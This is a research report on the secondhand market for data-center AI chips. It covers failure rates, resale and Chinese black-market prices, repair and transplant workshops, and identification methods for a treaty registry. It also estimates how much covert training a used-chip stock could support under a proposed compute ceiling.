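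The H100's memory may be a weak point as the chip ages. Uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per chip on the H100 as on the A100, mainly because each H100 had 96 GB of memory and each A100 had 40 GB. Both models allow up to 512 row replacements, so the H100 has fewer spares per gigabyte. Cui and colleagues saw eight row replacements fail on the H100s within five months and none on the A100s in two and a half years. These H100s were part of a combined processor module, so ordinary H100 servers may behave differently.

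Delta's chips were busy only 41 to 51 percent of the time, and the study ended before any of them could have grown old. Summit is a better test of heavy, prolonged use. Zeoli reports that its V100s ran at over 80 percent utilization for five and a half years, and that only 0.4 percent ever had a double-bit error, a memory fault that the chip can detect but not correct. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale*, by Oles, Schmedding and colleagues, found that these errors were rare on Summit but always ended the job. The 0.4 percent leaves out chips that failed in other ways, so it isn't a replacement rate. Goedecke looked for signs that Oak Ridge had to replace Summit's chips in bulk and found none.

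Titan, Summit's predecessor, had a much worse record. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyzes 19,319 of its GPUs, which ran at various times between 2012 and 2019. Of these, 3,093 had a double-bit error as their first failure and 1,127 lost their connection to the rest of the machine, for a total of 22 percent. The share failing over a full seven years would be higher, because many of the GPUs were in service for only part of the period.

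*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses data from the same machine but reaches a far more pessimistic estimate. It takes 2.8 years as the average time to failure and derives a failure rate of about 0.3 a year. At that rate, only about 30 percent of the chips would have survived four years without a failure. The estimate is probably this low because the 2.8 years covers only chips that failed and leaves out the large majority that never did.

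Cooling accounted for much of the difference in how long Titan's chips lasted. Cold air entered at the bottom of each cabinet, and chips near the top failed more often. Goedecke reads the published survival curves as showing that over 95 percent of the chips in the bottom cages were still working after three years. After six years, survival in the bottom cages ranged from over 90 percent in the coolest positions to a little over 60 percent in the warmest. A buyer of old chips would therefore want to know how their first owner cooled them.

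Some defects are hard to find before a sale. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that Meta traced 37 interruptions in a run on 32,000 GPUs to seven servers that produced wrong numbers, in some cases after several days of investigation. If each server held eight chips, about one server in 570 had this fault. A covert program that bought such a server might lose weeks to corrupted training before it found the cause.

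### How much of a retired lot works

When an operator clears out a hall of servers to make room for new ones, its engineers have already removed most of the chips that failed. About 95 percent of the remaining chips probably work, allowing for hidden faults and damage during removal and transport. That allowance is a judgment, since none of the fleet studies followed chips after they left the building. A pallet of chips that engineers had pulled out during repairs would be mostly faulty, and a buyer might not be able to tell it from a pallet of cleared-out chips in a photograph.

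The sales model starts from the chips Nvidia sold, so it must also account for those that failed in service. At Delta's replacement rates, 2 to 4 percent would fail within five years. Combined with the 95 percent, this leaves 91 to 93 percent of sold chips working, close to the model's placeholder of 90 percent. If modern chips aged as badly as Titan's, the share would be nearer 75 percent, and estimates of secondhand supply would fall by about a sixth. Physical failure is therefore a minor limit on what a covert program could obtain.

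### What could change the flow

A power shortage could lead owners to retire old chips or to keep them, depending on whether they can get new ones. Kshirsagar expects operators short of electricity to replace old chips with more efficient ones. At September 2026 rents, an H100 earned about $3.90 an hour per kilowatt of chip power and an A100 about $3.25. Because the H100 earns only a fifth more per kilowatt, replacing A100s with H100s would take something like a decade to pay off. Blackwell chips would pay off sooner, but they are scarce, and Rajgopal notes that new chips may need new buildings and cooling. Garman also named permits and construction times as limits, according to Converge Digest's *Cisco AI Summit* (2026). The flow of retired chips would rise most if chip factories caught up with demand while electricity remained scarce.

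A mild slump in demand would probably reduce the flow of retired chips at first. Companies short of cash would buy fewer new chips and, as Goedecke argues, keep running the ones they had. Only a deep slump would force operators to retire chips, because rents for A100s would have to fall by 60 to 75 percent to reach the running cost, and the H100's spot rent of $2.75 by about 85 percent. Even then, some owners might store their chips and wait for prices to recover. Linda Li of the recycling firm Re-Teck has warned that operators who don't plan for resale could end up with valuable hardware idle (Vincent 2026, *AI's GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem*). Stored chips use no power, which makes them harder for inspectors to find.

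Bankruptcies would release chips fastest, because a receiver sells whatever the company owned, regardless of age. The five largest owners are unlikely to fail, but others held 29 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or nearly 6 million H100-equivalents. If firms with a twentieth of that collapsed and their receivers broke up the sites, about 290,000 H100-equivalents would come onto the market, nearly three times the Hopper compute that the slow schedule releases in 2028. Loan terms reduce this risk somewhat, since Zeoli reports that loans secured on GPUs usually require repayment within three to five years, while the customer's contract is still running. Another cloud company may also well pay more for a working data center than brokers would pay for its parts, in which case the chips would stay in place under a new owner.

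## Resale markets and repair shops: what is traded and what identifies a chip

There are few published figures on the resale trade in data-center chips. Most of what outsiders know comes from dealers, who have a financial interest in the trade, and from reporters who have visited markets and workshops in China. A registry would have to track each chip through resale and repair, which it could do only if something on or inside the chip still identified it afterward.

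### From the server hall to the next owner

A large owner usually begins by signing a decommissioning contract with an ITAD firm, which agrees to clear out the machines by a set date. The firm either buys the lot outright or shares the resale proceeds with the owner. It may then pass the lot to a refurbisher, or to a broker who may never see the goods.

Testing raises the price of a secondhand chip considerably. In *Used GPUs for AI*, Philpot explains that a "used" chip is sold as is, at the buyer's risk, while a "refurbished" one has passed tests and may carry a warranty. Refurbished H100s sell for 15 to 25 percentage points more than used ones. If those are points of a new chip's price, about $30,000, refurbishing adds $4,500 to $7,500 per chip, which pays for a good deal of testing. Refurbishment would also be a convenient time to update a registry, because a technician has to switch the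 chip on, and its internal identifiers can't be read while it is off. Chips sold as is may not be switched on before the sale.

The refurbisher may also change the parts in a server without changing the serial number on its case. Used servers often need new memory and drives, according to Philpot. The American reseller Alta Technologies sells single GPUs as well as complete Nvidia servers.

Online marketplaces for used GPUs are recent. Compute Exchange opened one for used and refurbished GPUs in July 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026). The marketplace publishes price ranges but doesn't list who is offering what. A brokerage called Nodestream promised, in a company announcement carried by Fortune (2026), to keep out "unverified equipment and misrepresented deals", which suggests that neither is rare. Nodestream also plans to sell GPUs already installed in data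 centers. These chips would change owners without leaving their racks, so an inspector would find no shipping record of the sale.

Warranties give some idea of where a dealer's records stop. ServerMonkey, a refurbisher, covers most of its servers for a year, and Alta covers most of its listings for 90 days. ServerMonkey's warranty and a three-year plan from Alta apply only to the original buyer, so someone who resells such a machine has no reason to tell the refurbisher, and the next owner has no reason to get in touch. A warranty that followed the chip would give each new owner a reason to register it, at little cost to the authorities.

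### What used chips cost

IntuitionLabs, a software consultancy, gathered dated quotes from forums, dealers and Compute Exchange. Philpot, marketing director of the bitcoin-mining services company Luxor Technology, gives prices for early 2026. Hackaday's *Getting A Proprietary-Bus GPU Onto PCIe Enables Cheaper Local LLMs, For Now* (2026) reports the price a named buyer paid, which is rarer.

| Chip | Date | Price in dollars | Evidence |
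|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 16 GB, SXM | May 2026 | about 100 | One purchase |
| V100, 32 GB, PCIe | March 2026 | 600–1,200 | Forum reports |
| V100S, 32 GB, refurbished | August 2026 | 750–800 | One seller's asking price |
| A100, 40 GB, PCIe | April 2025 | 4,500 | One seller's asking price |
| A100, 40 GB, refurbished | Early 2026 | 7,800 | Dealer's listing |
| A100, 80 GB, PCIe | Early 2026 | 18,900 | Dealer's listing |
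| Board of eight A100s | Early 2026 | 14,500 (1,800 per chip) | eBay listing |
| A100, probably 40 GB | August 2026 | 2,000–4,000 | Forum report |
| A100, 80 GB | July–September 2026 | 7,000–9,500 | Marketplace's estimate |
| H100 | Mid-2024 | up to 50,000 | Trade article |
| H100, SXM, unused | December 2025 | 18,000 | One seller's asking price |
| Server of eight H100s | Early 2026 | 150,000–180,000 (about 19,000–22,500 per chip) | Trade article |
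| H100, PCIe | July–September 2026 | 16,000–20,000 | Marketplace's estimate |
| H100, SXM | July–September 2026 | 22,000–27,000 | Marketplace's estimate |

In early 2026, A100 prices ranged from $1,800 to $18,900 per chip. Differences in memory and socket explain some of the gap. One forum commenter put the price of an SXM A100 at about $2,500 "since most can't do anything with them", because few buyers own a board that fits. A government that could obtain or make such boards could use these chips and still buy them at the lower price.

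The discount is deepest on the oldest chips. Matching the 16-bit speed of one H100 takes about $800 of V100 modules at $100 each or about $8,000 of A100s at $2,500 each, while an H100 itself costs more than $20,000. These figures leave out boards, electricity and the labor of running eight V100s in place of each H100. They also would not hold for a large order, since Hackaday expected the $100 price to last only until more people noticed it.

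Nearly all the other prices are asking prices, which are weak evidence of what buyers paid. An overpriced card can stay listed for months while a cheap one sells in a day, so a search on any given date turns up too many high prices. Philpot concedes that private deals can close much lower. IntuitionLabs tried to check completed sales on eBay, but the site blocked its automated requests. The forum sellers are mostly hobbyists with one or two cards, and even among them the price of a 32 GB V100 varied twofold within a month.

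The two main collections of prices, from IntuitionLabs and Philpot, also overlap. Both give the same figures for a refurbished A100 and for the H100's peak price in 2024, but IntuitionLabs quotes a sentence from Philpot's article, so the match does not independently confirm those figures.

Dealers' statements about volume deserve even less weight. Philpot writes that hyperscalers replacing older fleets dominate the supply, but gives no count. Garman's statement that AWS had never retired a working A100 contradicts this for the largest cloud. Philpot also mentions companies closing AI projects and bitcoin miners leaving the GPU business, and in 2026 these sellers probably account for more of the A100s on offer than hyperscalers do. Alta advertises discounts of up to 80 percent as more used supply arrives, but this marketing claim doesn't show how large the supply is.

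Under the sales model's slow schedule, owners resell about 39,000 working A100s and A800s in 2026. At $2,500 to $8,000 each, those sales would total roughly $100 million to $310 million. IntuitionLabs cites a market-research estimate of $31.9 billion for the disposal of all kinds of IT equipment in 2026, so these chips would make up at most 1 percent of that business. A dealer's accurate description of the industry as large and mature therefore reveals almost nothing about how many accelerators pass through it.

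### The Chinese market

Used accelerators are scarcest in China, where reporters have also investigated them most. American law has barred the sale of A100s and H100s to China since 2022, but buying, selling and repairing them is legal inside the country. Nvidia sold A100s there for about two years before the ban, so an A100 in Shenzhen may have reached the country legally. The same is not true of an H100, which launched after the ban.

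In June 2023, two vendors in Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei electronics district offered small numbers of A100s at $20,000 each, double the usual price (The Japan Times, 2023). By late 2025, a whole A100 server cost about 200,000 yuan, or about $3,500 per chip if it held the usual eight, according to Digital Citizen's *China’s Nvidia Black Market Prices Surge as Chip Smuggling Routes Close*. By June 2026, the server price had risen to as much as 600,000 yuan, about $82,000 per server or $10,000 per chip, according to James (2026) in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*.

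The size of that premium depends on the card's memory. An American buyer could find 40 GB A100s for a fifth to two-fifths of that price, but Compute Exchange's range for 80 GB cards is not far below it. James attributes the rise to action against smugglers and a freeze at Chinese customs. Philpot had expected used A100 prices to fall by another 10 to 15 percent during 2026, but did not account for a market cut off from new supply.

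A government could afford enough A100s to match a thousand H100s. They would fill about 400 servers, which would cost $33 million at the June price. Finding that many servers in a shortage would be harder than paying for them, at least for a government that preferred to buy them rather than take them from its own companies.

Prices of new machines rose faster. A server with eight B300s costs roughly $400,000 in the United States, according to Thubron, in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. In China it sold for about 4 million yuan, or $590,000, at the start of 2026. The price reached about $1 million by April, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, and more than 8 million yuan by June. It was $2.8 million in early November, according to Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*,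 and up to $3.4 million later that month, according to Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*.

These are also traders' quotes. Ferreira describes B300 servers as openly for sale in late November. A week later, the Taiwanese news item *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) cited Shenzhen resellers who had none left at any price and were steering buyers to H200s, H100s and even A100s. The two accounts may concern different dealers, but either way, a $3 million quote for servers that are out of stock is not a market price. The resellers' advice shows how a shortage of new chips shifts demand to older ones, which is probably also why the price of A100 servers tripled.

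Ownership is also hard to establish. The Standard's sources said that many Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their own books for fear of American sanctions. The company using a chip may therefore not appear as its owner in any accounts, and a registry that relied on company declarations would list the wrong company from the start.

### The B300s offered in November 2026

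On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department announced a rule against Chinese companies renting advanced chips in foreign data centers, which took effect three days later. Three people told CNBC that by November 25 sellers were offering an unusually large number of Nvidia chips, including thousands of B300s (Stan, 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). One of them, Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart, linked the surge directly to the rule and said one seller had given it as the reason for selling. The other two said the chips had been meant for data centers that rent to Chinese companies.

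These chips had not been retired, and many of them may never have run in a data center. They reached the market because it had become illegal for their owners to serve their customers. *高端GPU“急寻下家* (2026), 东方财富网's Chinese account of the CNBC report, says the sellers were still finding buyers and negotiating, so these were offers and not completed sales. Several brokers may have been advertising the same lot, so "thousands" may count some chips more than once.

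Even so, five thousand B300s would equal about 12,600 H100-equivalents, as much compute as all the used A100s and A800s that would reach the market in 2026 under the slow schedule. A model based on retirement ages can't predict a surge like this, because a change in the law caused it.

The chips seem to have been stuck outside China. 方 reports that B300 rents in the United States fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 in late November, while rents inside China rose by nearly 10 percent from mid-November. Asian data centers began looking for American tenants. According to Stan, Nvidia reportedly stopped server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. Stan also describes a Shenzhen vendor with Russian and Iranian customers.

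An agreement to limit AI training could set off the same kind of sale on a larger scale, since some owners could no longer use their hardware as planned. CNBC's report came nine days after the Commerce Department's announcement, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows ten days before inspectors are monitoring the largest clusters. If governments debated the terms in public for months beforehand, owners would have much longer to sell, and the chips might already be dispersed when inspectors arrived.

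New chips sold through brokers have to be tracked differently from used ones. An investigator can trace a B300 that has had one owner forward from the factory, because it should still match Nvidia's shipping records. A six-year-old A100 may have passed through an ITAD firm, a refurbisher and two brokers, any of which could have closed since. Operators' fleet records are the natural source for a census of used chips, but they would miss unused ones, so any first count would also have to include distributors' and brokers' warehouses. Private sellers hold some unused chips too. IntuitionLabs found three H100s, still in their boxes, which one such seller offered on Reddit in December 2025.

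### Repair shops

In the United States, a customer can usually get Nvidia to replace a faulty chip under warranty, which normally lasts three years. Nvidia cannot legally offer that service for restricted chips in China, and independent workshops have taken its place. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) carries a Reuters investigation of the trade from July 2025. Two firms in Shenzhen told Reuters that around a dozen companies offered such repairs. Both said they mostly fixed H100s, along with A100s and other models.

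The larger of the two had repaired gaming cards for 15 years before it turned to AI chips in late 2024. It said it now fixed up to 500 a month and had a test room with space for 256 servers. The other, which had switched from renting out GPUs to repairs, said it could repair up to 200 a month. Their work included software tests, finding faults in circuit boards and memory, and replacing broken parts.

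The two firms reported these capacities themselves, and together they could make 8,400 repairs a year at full capacity. TechRadar's *Potentially tens of thousands of faulty Nvidia AI chips* based its headline on the assumption that a dozen firms might work at a similar rate. Twelve firms at 500 repairs a month would make 72,000 a year. But the second firm claimed less than half as many as the first, and if the other ten matched the second, the total would be about 32,000 even at full capacity. The evidence supports an estimate of thousands of repairs a year, and any higher figure depends on guesses about firms that Reuters did not describe.

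Reuters' industry sources said a GPU lasts two to five years before it needs fixing. If so, 700 repairs a month imply that the two firms' customers have roughly 17,000 to 42,000 chips in use. Nvidia lawfully sold about 120,000 A800s in China, so a stock of that size would not by itself prove smuggling. The predominance of H100s is much stronger evidence, because no Chinese customer could lawfully have bought one from Nvidia.

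An interval of two to five years can be consistent with the low replacement rates at Delta because the two figures measure different things. Repairers see only faulty hardware, they count faults that leave the processor intact, and some of their customers had run chips around the clock for years, unlike Delta's users.

The first firm charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per repair. At the end of 2025, an A100 in a Chinese server was worth about $3,500, so many broken ones would not have been worth repairing at the higher fee. If an A100 were worth $10,000, nearly all of them would be. The share of old chips that work therefore depends partly on their price, and a shortage leads repair shops to fix some chips that would otherwise stay broken. Nvidia told Reuters that using restricted products without its support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", but a workshop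 that repairs up to 500 chips a month is fairly good evidence against that claim.

### Salvage and conversion

Some workshops even move the processor itself. For *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET*, a documentary filmed in Hong Kong, mainland China and Taiwan, the American hardware channel Gamers Nexus (2025) visited independent shops that took processors and memory from the dead boards of export-controlled GPUs and built cards by hand with more memory than any version Nvidia sells. One man the crew met considered it a minor job to remove a processor from its board and reattach it. Gamers Nexus also spoke to a buyer in the United States who stripped graphics cards and sent only the GPUs to Chinese companies, which is illegal under American export law.

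Factories also do this work. 3DTested's *RTX 5090s get ready to blow with AI-focused makeovers in China* describes production lines that move the processor and memory of a top gaming card to a new board, with a cooler suited to servers. The forum thread *Nvidia RTX 3090 sent in to repairer was missing the GPU* discusses a card that arrived for repair without its processor and memory. One participant had seen sellers ask more than $300 for a board and cooler they openly described as lacking both.

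These cases mostly involve gaming cards, whose memory sits on the board as separate chips that a workshop can replace or add to. In the P100 and every later data-center chip discussed here, Nvidia mounts the memory inside the same sealed package as the processor. A workshop could move that package as a unit, but it could not easily repair or enlarge the memory. The same skills apply to moving data-center chips, and workshops have an incentive to do it because an A100 or H100 is worth far more than its board. Reuters' account of H100 repairs mentions boards, memory faults and broken parts, but gives no count of processors moved to new boards. Transplants of data-center chips are therefore plausible, but how common they are is unknown.

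Fitting a server module to an ordinary computer is much easier to document. The buyer in Hackaday's story paid about $100 for an SXM V100 and another $100 for an adapter that let it run in a normal PC. Tom's Hardware's *$200 'socketed' Nvidia AI GPU for servers hacked into a PCIe card* covers the same conversion and reports good results running AI models. A single chip on an adapter has no fast links to other chips, so this is a poor way to build a training cluster. But adapters give loose modules a use, and so a price, after their servers are gone. A registry would therefore be wrong to write off modules on the assumption that nobody can run them without a server.

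Data-center processors also turn up under different names in mining cards. In 2021 Nvidia sold the CMP 170HX, a cryptocurrency mining card with 8 GB of memory that uses the A100's processor design with part of it switched off. An earlier mining card uses the V100's processor. One owner bought one for $160 and found that it could run image and language models, though its matrix arithmetic was slower than a V100's and its connection to the computer was extremely narrow. Nvidia imposed such limits to make the cards of little use for other work. Exceeding the draft treaty's memory limit would take more than 160 CMP 170HX cards. These cards add little to the compute available for training, but a census that searched for the name "A100" would miss them.

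### Four ways to identify a chip

To use a registry, an inspector must be able to confirm that the chip in front of them is the one in the records. Nvidia's accelerators carry up to four kinds of identification, and how useful each one is depends mainly on where it is.

The printed label is the easiest identifier to read and to forge. It may be on the server's case, the cooler or the board, and a label on the case doesn't identify any of the eight accelerators inside. Even markings on the processor can be false. Tom's Hardware's *Scam Nvidia RTX 4090 uses a relabeled RTX 3080 Ti GPU* describes a gaming card that reached an American repair shop with an older processor relabeled as a newer one and counterfeit memory chips. The buyer could not have spotted the fraud when buying the card.

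Nvidia also stores a serial number in a small memory chip on the accelerator's board. This number should match the one printed on the board, and monitoring software can read it without anyone opening the server, which is convenient for an inventory of thousands of machines. But the number identifies the board, so if a workshop moves the processor to another board, the processor appears under that board's number.

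The third identifier is a unique number stored inside the processor. Nvidia records it during manufacture by setting a pattern of microscopic fuses that nobody can later reset. Its data-center chips have had such a number since at least the P100. The number is not printed on any label, so a technician has to power up the chip to read it. Because it is part of the silicon, it stays with the processor.

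An owner could still deceive an inspector who reads the fused number on the owner's computer, by altering the software to display a different one. Cryptographic attestation addresses this. Each H100 contains a secret key, also set at the factory, and Nvidia issues a certificate for the matching public key. The inspector sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns a report that includes the number and a signature that only its secret key could have produced. The inspector then checks the signature against Nvidia's certificate. The owner can't reuse an old report, because the random number is new each time. Nvidia built the feature so that cloud customers could confirm that they were sending private data to a genuine, properly configured chip, but a registry could use it too.

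| Identification | P100 and V100 | A100 | Hopper and Blackwell | If the processor moves to another board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed label | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stays behind |
| Serial number stored on the board | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stays behind |
| Number fused into the processor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Moves with the processor |
| Cryptographic attestation | No | Limited preview only | Yes | Should move with the processor |

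The last entry is an inference from where the key is kept. No published test on a transplanted H100 appears to have confirmed it.

The chip generations that most need tracking in 2026 have the weakest identification. Almost none of the A100s and A800s can prove their identity by answering a cryptographic challenge, so a registry would have to rely on the identification numbers fused into them. Inspectors could make those numbers much more trustworthy by plugging a sample of chips into their own computer, although that means taking working servers apart. Identification will improve as Hopper chips retire, because most of the chips resold around 2030 will be able to answer a challenge.

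Recording the board's serial together with the number fused into the processor would be better than recording either alone, because a known processor on an unknown board, or an unknown processor on a known board, would reveal a transplant. The second case might mean that the original chip had gone to a hidden site. Paired records would also make it harder to shred an empty board and report that its chip was destroyed. The draft treaty would prohibit salvage from destroyed chips, which is hard to detect if the only record is a list of board serials. Honest repairs would also produce mismatches, so workshops would need to report each swap, but the ones in Shenzhen asked Reuters not to name them because they feared official attention.

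Attestation shows that a particular chip responded, but not where that chip is. An owner could relay the inspector's request over a network to the right chip in another building. Attestation also depends on the owner's cooperation, since the chip has to be installed, powered and running suitable software. For chips in storage, inspectors would have to rely on labels, seals and counting, unless they took each one out and switched it on.

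## How much training a secondhand stock could support

Old chips help a covert program only as far as it can finish useful training on them. One formula gives the amount:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds

An A100 peaks at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 35 percent utilization, 10,000 of them perform about 1.1 × 10^18 useful operations a second. They would pass the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in just under 11 days and reach about 3.4 × 10^25 in a year. A hundred thousand A100s would pass the ceiling in about 25 hours. A V100 peaks at 125 trillion operations a second. At 30 percent utilization, 10,000 of them would pass the ceiling in 31 days and reach 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in a year.

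Ten thousand chips is roughly a quarter of the working A100s that change hands in 2026 under the sales model's slow schedule. A hundred thousand is about 6 percent of all A100s and A800s Nvidia ever sold, so probably only a government that could requisition chips from its own companies would gather that many.

Utilization is the most debatable input because it depends on the engineers' skill and the quality of the network. Even if a badly matched cluster reached only 10 percent utilization, 10,000 A100s would still pass 10^24 FLOP in about 37 days.

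A program willing to train for a year would need far fewer chips. About 290 A100s (37 eight-chip servers) or about 850 V100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in that time. A pair of servers with 16 A100s, which the draft leaves undeclared, would take 18 years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but a little over two months to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level above which developers must ask for approval.

### Old chips measured against real models

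Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. OpenAI's original GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, according to outside estimates. The largest known run in an Epoch AI summary is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Developers have probably used more compute since then. The commentator Nesov estimates in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* that the largest pretraining runs of 2026 use about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Nesov inferred the figure, since the developers have not published their own.

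Many strong models take much less compute. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP. This figure comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

| Training run | FLOP | 10,000 V100s | 10,000 A100s | 100,000 A100s |
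|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty's ceiling | 10^24 | 31 days | 11 days | 25 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 4 months | 6 weeks | 4 days |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 1.7 years | 7 months | 3 weeks |
| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 10^26 | 8.4 years | 2.9 years | 3.5 months |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 42 years | 15 years | 1.5 years |
| Largest 2026 run (Nesov's estimate) | 1.3 × 10^27 | 110 years | 38 years | 3.8 years |

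A stock of old chips is a serious threat under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, but it counts for very little in an open race. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single site could complete over 20 GPT-4-scale runs a month, while 10,000 A100s would complete fewer than two a year. The largest site has grown since then, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts it at 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026, about 475 times the capacity of 10,000 A100s.

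OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to *AI「GPT-6 Astra」は10万基以上のNVIDIA製GPUでトレーニングされていた* (ずんこ。, 2026). If those were Blackwells, it would take about 730,000 A100s to match them, or roughly two-fifths of all the A100s and A800s ever sold.

No company would choose the runs in the table that last many years, because a rival could start later with better chips and methods and still finish first. Epoch AI uses this reasoning to estimate how long a run is worth continuing. An agreement that froze progress in both chips and methods would remove much of that pressure, so someone violating it might reasonably continue a run for longer than any commercial developer would.

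About 29,000 A100s could perform 10^26 FLOP of training in a year, which is fewer than the slow schedule releases in 2026. backslashN calls Anthropic's disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, because some assume inspectors will monitor every cluster large enough to matter. Nesov points out in a reply that the disclosure covers most of the year's Claude models and leaves room for the strongest, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. To get the same results, a covert program would also need Anthropic's training methods, which are secret. With the methods of early 2025, 10^26 FLOP produced a model of that period, and Epoch AI identifies xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first to exceed that amount.

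### Runs that developers have completed on these chips

The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research center in Abu Dhabi, trained Falcon-180B in 2023 on up to 4,096 A100s rented from Amazon. The model has 180 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. At the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly four times the draft's ceiling. The institute reported about 7 million chip-hours, which implies that the A100s ran at about 48 percent of their peak speed. They were the 40 GB version, and the connections between servers were slower than in a purpose-built supercomputer.

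A smaller project is closer to what a patient cheat might attempt. In 2022 BigScience, an open collaboration of researchers, trained the BLOOM model on 384 A100s in 48 servers at a French public supercomputing center. The run took about three and a half months, including pauses, and used roughly 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, about a third of what the chips could have performed at peak speed in that time. At the same pace, the servers would have crossed the draft's ceiling in nine or ten months.

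There is less evidence for V100s. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on them in 2020, using about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Passing the ceiling on V100s would take a run about three times as large, which looks feasible. In a year, 10,000 V100s could supply slightly more training compute than went into Meta's Llama-3 70B or the Chinese model Yi Lightning. Epoch AI estimates that each used just under 10^25 FLOP.

All of these clusters were uniform and professionally maintained. No comparable public record exists of a large training run on chips collected from brokers, so the main uncertainty is how much speed such a cluster would lose.

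### What slows down an old cluster

Memory is the most obvious shortage. In the usual method of training, each parameter takes up about 16 bytes, because the chips store the parameter, its next correction and running averages of past corrections. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1.1 terabytes, which fills 14 A100s with 80 GB each, 28 with 40 GB, or 70 V100s with 16 GB, not counting working data. Standard software can spread this load over a large cluster, and 10,000 of the 16 GB V100s have 160 terabytes in total. But spreading the load adds traffic between chips, so chips with less memory need better networking.

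Older chips also lack some number formats. The A100 lacks the 8-bit format that doubles an H100's peak speed. The V100 also lacks bfloat16, and its own 16-bit format covers a much narrower range of sizes, so very small corrections can round to zero and large values can overflow. Engineers scale the numbers up and down during training to avoid this, but that doesn't always work. Before building BLOOM, BigScience tried to train a 104-billion-parameter model on V100s, but the run broke down and couldn't be recovered. BigScience suspected the number format. GPT-3 was larger and trained successfully on the same generation of chips, so a run of this size is possible with enough skill and luck.

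Software is a growing nuisance for V100 owners. CUDA 13 still supports the A100 but has dropped the V100, so developers of newer training software have less and less reason to support the V100. FlashAttention-2, a widely used routine that speeds up one of the most demanding steps in a language model, was written for the A100's generation and later ones. A covert program could write its own routines, but that would take engineers' time.

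A buyer who collects chips from several sellers will have a mix of types, which wastes speed because the chips in a run work in step. If 5,000 A100s and 5,000 V100s each take an equal share of the work, the A100s spend most of their time waiting and the cluster loses about 43 percent of its combined peak speed. Engineers can give the V100s smaller shares, but then they have to rebalance the work whenever they add chips or one fails. It may be simpler to put each type in its own cluster with its own job.

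Networking may be the hardest part to buy secondhand, because sellers often offer servers without the switches and cables that connected them. Ten thousand A100s fill 1,250 servers, and if every chip has its own network port, a full-speed network built from 40-port switches needs about 1,250 switches. A thinner network, like Falcon's, would be cheaper and slower. An intelligence agency might notice large orders for such switches more easily than the chips, since a buyer with no declared data center has few other uses for them.

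If all these problems together cut utilization from 35 to 20 percent, 10,000 A100s would take 19 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. The delay of about eight days would matter little in a program that had already spent months collecting hardware. For a run the size of Grok 4's, the same drop in utilization would add 11 years.

### Power and visibility

Older chips use more electricity for the same work. Matching one H100 in 16-bit arithmetic takes 3.2 A100s, which together draw about 1,270 watts, or 1.8 times the H100's 700. Matching it with V100s takes 3.4 times the H100's power. The earlier figure of 6 megawatts for a site with 5,000 H100s implies that a site draws about 1.7 times as much power as its chips alone. At that ratio, a site with 10,000 A100s needs about 7 megawatts, while one with enough H100s to match them would need less than 4.

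The A100's lower compute per watt matters most near 10 megawatts, the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to detect sites reliably. A site just under 10 megawatts could hold about 8,300 H100s, or enough A100s to match the compute of only 4,600 H100s. A site with 100,000 A100s would draw nearly 70 megawatts and would be very hard to hide.

Smaller violations stay far below the threshold. The 290 A100s that could reach 10^24 FLOP in a year would draw about 200 kilowatts, about as much as 180 American homes, and many ordinary factories use more. The cost of electricity wouldn't discourage anyone either. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, powering the 11-day run on 10,000 A100s would cost about $175,000.

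### Getting more from each FLOP

The training times in the table don't account for continuing improvements in training methods. According to the older estimate, the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, but that estimate covers only pretraining from 2012 to 2023.

Newer estimates are higher and much less certain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, it fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. The paper's overall estimate for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates about tenfold a year, with a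 range from 2 to 50, and notes that many such lines rest on only a handful of models.

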